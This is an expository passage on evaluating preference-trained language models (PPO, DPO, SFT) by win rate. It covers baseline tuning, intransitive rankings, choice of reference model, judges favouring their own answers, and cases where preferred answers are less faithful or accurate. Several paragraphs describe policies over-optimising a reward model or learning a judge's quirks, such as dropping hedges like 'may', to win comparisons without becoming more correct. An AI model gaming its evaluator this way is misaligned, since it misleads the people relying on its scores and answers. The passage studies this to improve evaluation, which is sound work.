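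Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared DPO and PPO more broadly in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used each method on five preference datasets, starting each time from the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model, Tülu 2. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO, a small but statistically significant lead. It did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse on truthfulness (2.5). On AlpacaEval 2, PPO led by 3.4 points, almost five times its average lead.

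The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between the two methods. With DPO alone, changing the preference dataset moved the average score from 51.5 to 61.0. A new method that comes with new data can therefore beat a PPO baseline by a wide margin even if the method itself adds nothing.

Later papers still disagree about whether DPO or PPO is stronger. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that DPO outperformed PPO, and attributes this to PPO over-optimising its reward model. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies suggesting that training on a model's own fresh answers, as PPO does, often works better than training on a fixed set, as DPO does. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) cites the original DPO paper as evidence that PPO performs worse, but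 also notes that PPO is sensitive to its settings, which is a reason to be careful with that evidence.

A PPO baseline can fail without anyone noticing. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) identifies three repeatable failures in small models: the model can collapse while optimizing for reward, low-precision arithmetic can produce numbers too large to represent, and the trainable weights can silently stop updating. If the weights never update, the PPO baseline is identical to the SFT model.

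Giving every method the same settings doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because different methods can need different settings. In AlpacaFarm, even the same PPO algorithm needed a KL penalty ten times as strong with human labels as with simulated ones. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) uses the same settings across methods in most of its experiments, which prevents researchers from tuning only their own method.

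Tuning one method more than the other can create a lead by itself. Suppose two methods are equally good on average, and the win rate of each run varies by chance with a standard deviation of two points. A researcher who tries ten settings of the new method, keeps the best and runs the baseline once will, on average, find a lead of about three points. Researchers can guard against this by reporting how many settings they tried for each method.

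### When the winner depends on the baseline

Even a well-tuned baseline is only one opponent. If A beats B and B beats C, we would expect A to beat C, a property called transitivity. Win rates don't guarantee it. Take three models and a test set with equal numbers of factual questions, requests for advice and coding problems. The table gives the quality of each model's answers:

| | Factual questions | Advice | Coding |
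|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| PPO | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| DPO | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Even when SFT, PPO and DPO models have the same average quality, their ranking by win rate can depend on the baseline. Suppose a judge that always picks the better answer prefers SFT to PPO on two-thirds of prompts, PPO to DPO on two-thirds, and DPO to SFT on two-thirds. DPO then looks best against the SFT baseline, SFT looks best against the PPO baseline, and PPO looks best against the DPO baseline.

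A judge can also contradict itself on a single prompt, for example by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured such contradictions in AlpacaEval comparisons among three models. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, they occurred on 4% of prompts when the models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in both cases. The contradictions arose partly because judges changed their preference when the answers swapped places, but some remained where the order had no effect.

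Averaging over prompts removed the outright cycles. Among 20 models, no three beat one another in a circle once the researchers had shown each pair of answers in both orders. But the win rates still did not fit on a single scale. On such a scale, the odds of winning multiply:

$$\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} = \frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} \times \frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}$$

GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Multiplying the odds, 1 and 2.125, gives GPT-4 Turbo an expected win rate of 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Its actual win rate was 72%.

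The formula can also predict a direct comparison closely. In the tuned-PPO experiment, PPO scored 72.5% against SFT and DPO scored 68.5%, counting ties as half a win. From these figures, the formula predicts that PPO would score 55% against DPO, and in the direct comparison it scored 56%.

Small departures from a single scale can reorder closely matched models. The 20-model study used each model in turn as the baseline, which produced 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models held the same position in all of them. On average, two rankings gave the same position to 61% of the models. Requiring identical positions is a strict test, since a tiny change in win rates can make two nearly equal models swap places.

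*Pair Difficulty Matters* gives a reason not to put too much weight on intransitivity. Its six judges produced no outright cycles on either of two sets of texts. In most violations of transitivity, the judge rated A and B as tied and B and C as tied, but preferred A to C. That is reasonable if two small differences add up to a noticeable one. One judge violated transitivity in 27% of triples of school texts and another in about 11%, yet they recovered the human ranking about equally well.

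### Choosing a reference model

Some baselines also give more information than others. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as reference models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Five judges each compared every pair of models on every prompt, making 866,250 comparisons in total. The researchers then checked how well they could recover each judge's full ranking from comparisons with a single reference model.

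Average models worked best as references. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the mid-level Gemma 3 27B gave a Kendall's tau of 0.957, meaning about 5 of the 231 model pairs were in the wrong order. With o3, the strongest of the 22 models, tau fell to 0.818, or about 21 pairs. A very strong reference wastes comparisons, because when it beats every other model on a prompt, that prompt can't show which of the others is better. This happened with o3 on about 500 of the 750 prompts.

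The choice of reference model affected agreement with people about as much as the choice of judge, or more. Tau with Arena's human ranking differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst references, depending on the judge, and by 0.18 between the best and worst judges when each compared all pairs. Even the best judge reached a tau of only 0.51 when comparing all pairs, so a good reference model can't make up for a judge whose preferences differ from people's.

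To separate two models, a prompt has to produce different verdicts for them against the reference. This happened on 61% of prompts with the most informative reference, o3 Mini, and on 45% with o3. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting the better model, using a one-sided test at the 5% level:

| Better model's share of informative prompts (%) | Informative prompts needed | Total prompts, o3 Mini as reference | Total prompts, o3 as reference |
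|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65 | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70 | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75 | 23 | 38 | 52 |

The benchmark's 750 prompts are too few to detect the smallest difference, whichever reference is used. Comparing the two models directly would take only 617 prompts if the judge always picked a winner, because every prompt would then be informative.

The researchers therefore advise against using an outside reference model when there is a natural baseline. A new training method should be compared directly with the similar method it is meant to improve on, and the paper should draw no conclusions about other pairs. If there are two or three models, they recommend comparing every pair. For a full leaderboard, they recommend choosing a mid-level reference, running a small trial to check how informative it is, and reporting the result.

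This advice supports using SFT and standard PPO as baselines. It also supports comparing two PPO models directly, because comparing each with SFT can hide a difference between them, as it did for length-only and standard PPO on Stack. Comparing SFT, standard PPO and the new model in all three pairings on 500 prompts takes 1,500 judgements, which would cost $18 at AlpacaFarm's price.

### Judges that favour their own answers

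Another problem with the 20-model study is that GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and one of the models being judged. Judges tend to favour answers from their own model, a bias called self-preference. This bias is hard to measure because a judge may rank its own answer first when that answer really is the best.

Ansari and colleagues solved this by comparing rankings of the same answer. In their study of doctors' questions, they took the average rank that the seven other judges gave an answer and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the other judges rank an answer 4.5 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the difference is 1.5 places.

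All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, or about 17 percentage points of win rate. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.5 to 0.6 places. The judges did not see who had written each answer, and adding the names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places.

Judges may favour their own answers because the writing is familiar. Ansari and colleagues describe earlier work in which model judges gave higher ratings than people did to text that a model could easily predict. A model's own writing is usually easy for it to predict. In other work they describe, a detailed scoring guide didn't remove the bias, even when each item asked for a yes or no.

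Self-preference should affect a PPO model and its SFT baseline about equally, unless the judge also supplied the training labels. In that case, the PPO model can learn the judge's preferences, including ones that people don't share.

The judge's biases can inflate a win rate. Suppose PPO training raises a model's Bradley-Terry score over the SFT baseline by 0.2 for qualities that people value and by 0.3 for quirks of the judge. People will prefer the PPO model to SFT 55% of the time, but the judge will prefer it 62% of the time. A second judge that shares half of the quirks will prefer it 59% of the time. Switching to that judge removes only part of the error, and the agreement between the two judges may be mistaken for confirmation.

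The gain that vanished in AlpacaFarm fits this pattern, since the same annotators labelled the training pairs and judged the result. But a shared judge doesn't make every gain false. When people judged both models against Davinci003, PPO trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt still beat SFT by six points.

Ivison and colleagues provide another comparison, though they did not design it to test shared judges. They trained DPO models on AlpacaFarm preferences from people and from GPT-4. Human labels raised the average instruction-following score by 0.3 points over SFT, and GPT-4's labels raised it by 2.1. Two of the three tests in that average are versions of AlpacaEval, which uses a GPT-4 judge, so some of the extra gain may come from using related models to label the training data and judge the results. The gain could also have other explanations, since the GPT-4 dataset had twice as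 many pairs and produced a better truthfulness score.

Using separate signals for training and evaluation is safer. In their dialogue experiment, Xu and colleagues trained on human preferences, then evaluated the models with GPT-4 and a reward model not used in training. Both evaluators rated PPO above DPO. They might still share a bias, such as one toward longer responses, but PPO training could not have exploited quirks specific to either evaluator.

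### Preferred answers and correct answers

If the baseline were fair and an independent judge matched people perfectly, a high win rate would show that people prefer the new model's answers to the baseline's. The new model's answers could still be worse, because people can prefer wrong answers.

*Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae et al., 2024) compared summaries of Reddit posts from an SFT model with those from DPO and PPO models trained on human preferences. Two automatic checkers scored faithfulness, meaning how well the post supported what the summary stated. On AlignScore, SFT scored 89.2, DPO 88.1 and PPO 83.1. On FactCC, they scored 64.2, 61.7 and 54.4 respectively.

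In the original DPO paper's human study, which also used summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred PPO's summaries to SFT's 57% of the time. Choi and colleagues downloaded their PPO model, so it may differ from the one in the DPO study. If the two are similar, people preferred the model whose summaries were less faithful.

A model judge made the same kind of choice within a single experiment. Choi and colleagues trained another model to favour its own most probable summaries over randomly sampled ones, using no human labels. Their model scored 3.5 points higher than DPO on AlignScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness, but GPT-3.5 preferred DPO's summaries in 52.7% of 5,332 comparisons. DPO's lead in those comparisons is small but well outside the sampling error. Automatic checkers like AlignScore also make mistakes, so human fact-checking of the same summaries would be stronger evidence.

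Preference and correctness don't always pull apart. The outcome depends on the preference data, as these results from Ivison and colleagues show:

| Training | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Coding | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.2 | 56.6 | 45.1 | 91.8 |
| DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena (2024) | 50.7 | 56.7 | 37.7 | 58.1 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 52.8 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 91.9 |

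Both DPO models improved by similar amounts at instruction following, the category that includes the AlpacaEval win rates, but results in that category alone would not show how much the models differed in others. The model trained on real users' votes lost 7 points on coding and 34 on safety. The one trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which annotators score separate qualities of each answer, lost nothing on either and gained almost 13 points on truthfulness. Neither model gained more than a point on factual knowledge.

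Changing the reward model can also move win rate and accuracy in different directions. Ivison and colleagues replaced PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on a wider mix of data. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 26.1% to 31.6%, but accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school math problems, fell from 53.0% to 51.5%. Another large reward model, trained only on UltraFeedback, raised GSM8k accuracy to 58.0% but the win rate to only 26.7%. Choosing between the two resulting policies by win rate would select the one that scored 6.5 points lower on GSM8k.

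Training for longer also raised AlpacaEval scores but lowered scores on GSM8k and on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions. Lambert sees a similar pattern across the field, with preference training producing large gains on automatic chat leaderboards but not proportional gains on evaluations that are harder to game.

Win rates may miss errors partly because some errors are hard to notice. Chen and colleagues changed scientific claims in two ways, by widening their scope or by making them stronger. For example, if a claim says that a method may improve performance in one river basin, saying that it does so in all basins widens the scope, while saying that it "substantially and consistently improves" performance makes the claim stronger. The seven judges noticed changes of scope 12 percentage points more often than changes of strength. If other judges share this weakness,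 a PPO model that learns to drop words like "may" could become less accurate without losing comparisons.

A defender of win rates can reply that preference is the right target for many tasks, such as writing a wedding toast or a friendly reply to a neighbour, that have no answer key. If most readers prefer one version after reading both, it is hard to say in what sense the other is better. Lambert makes the related point that preference training, done well, makes models easier and more enjoyable to work with in everyday use. These are real improvements even if no accuracy benchmark measures them.

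The reply works for some criteria but not others. Chen and colleagues note that rewriting a claim in a more formal style should change the verdict if the criterion is tone, but not if the criterion is whether the evidence supports the claim. Choosing the funnier toast involves no prediction, but someone who chooses the more confident answer about a drug interaction expects it to be true and would change their mind on learning that it is false.

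Even accurate human ratings can fail to measure the outcome of interest. *Pair Difficulty Matters* used teachers' judgements of which texts students would find easier to understand, and notes that these judgements don't measure how well students understood the texts. Similarly, a preference for one explanation over another is weak evidence about which one people learn more from.

Most test sets mix tasks where preference is the goal with tasks where it is only evidence of something else, such as correctness. Suppose PPO beats SFT on 58% of 500 prompts, of which 300 are open-ended and 200 are factual. It might win 65% of the open-ended comparisons and 47.5% of the factual ones. Reporting the two groups separately would show that the whole lead came from the open-ended prompts. On the factual ones, researchers could check both models' answers against known facts instead of relying on a judge's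 preference.
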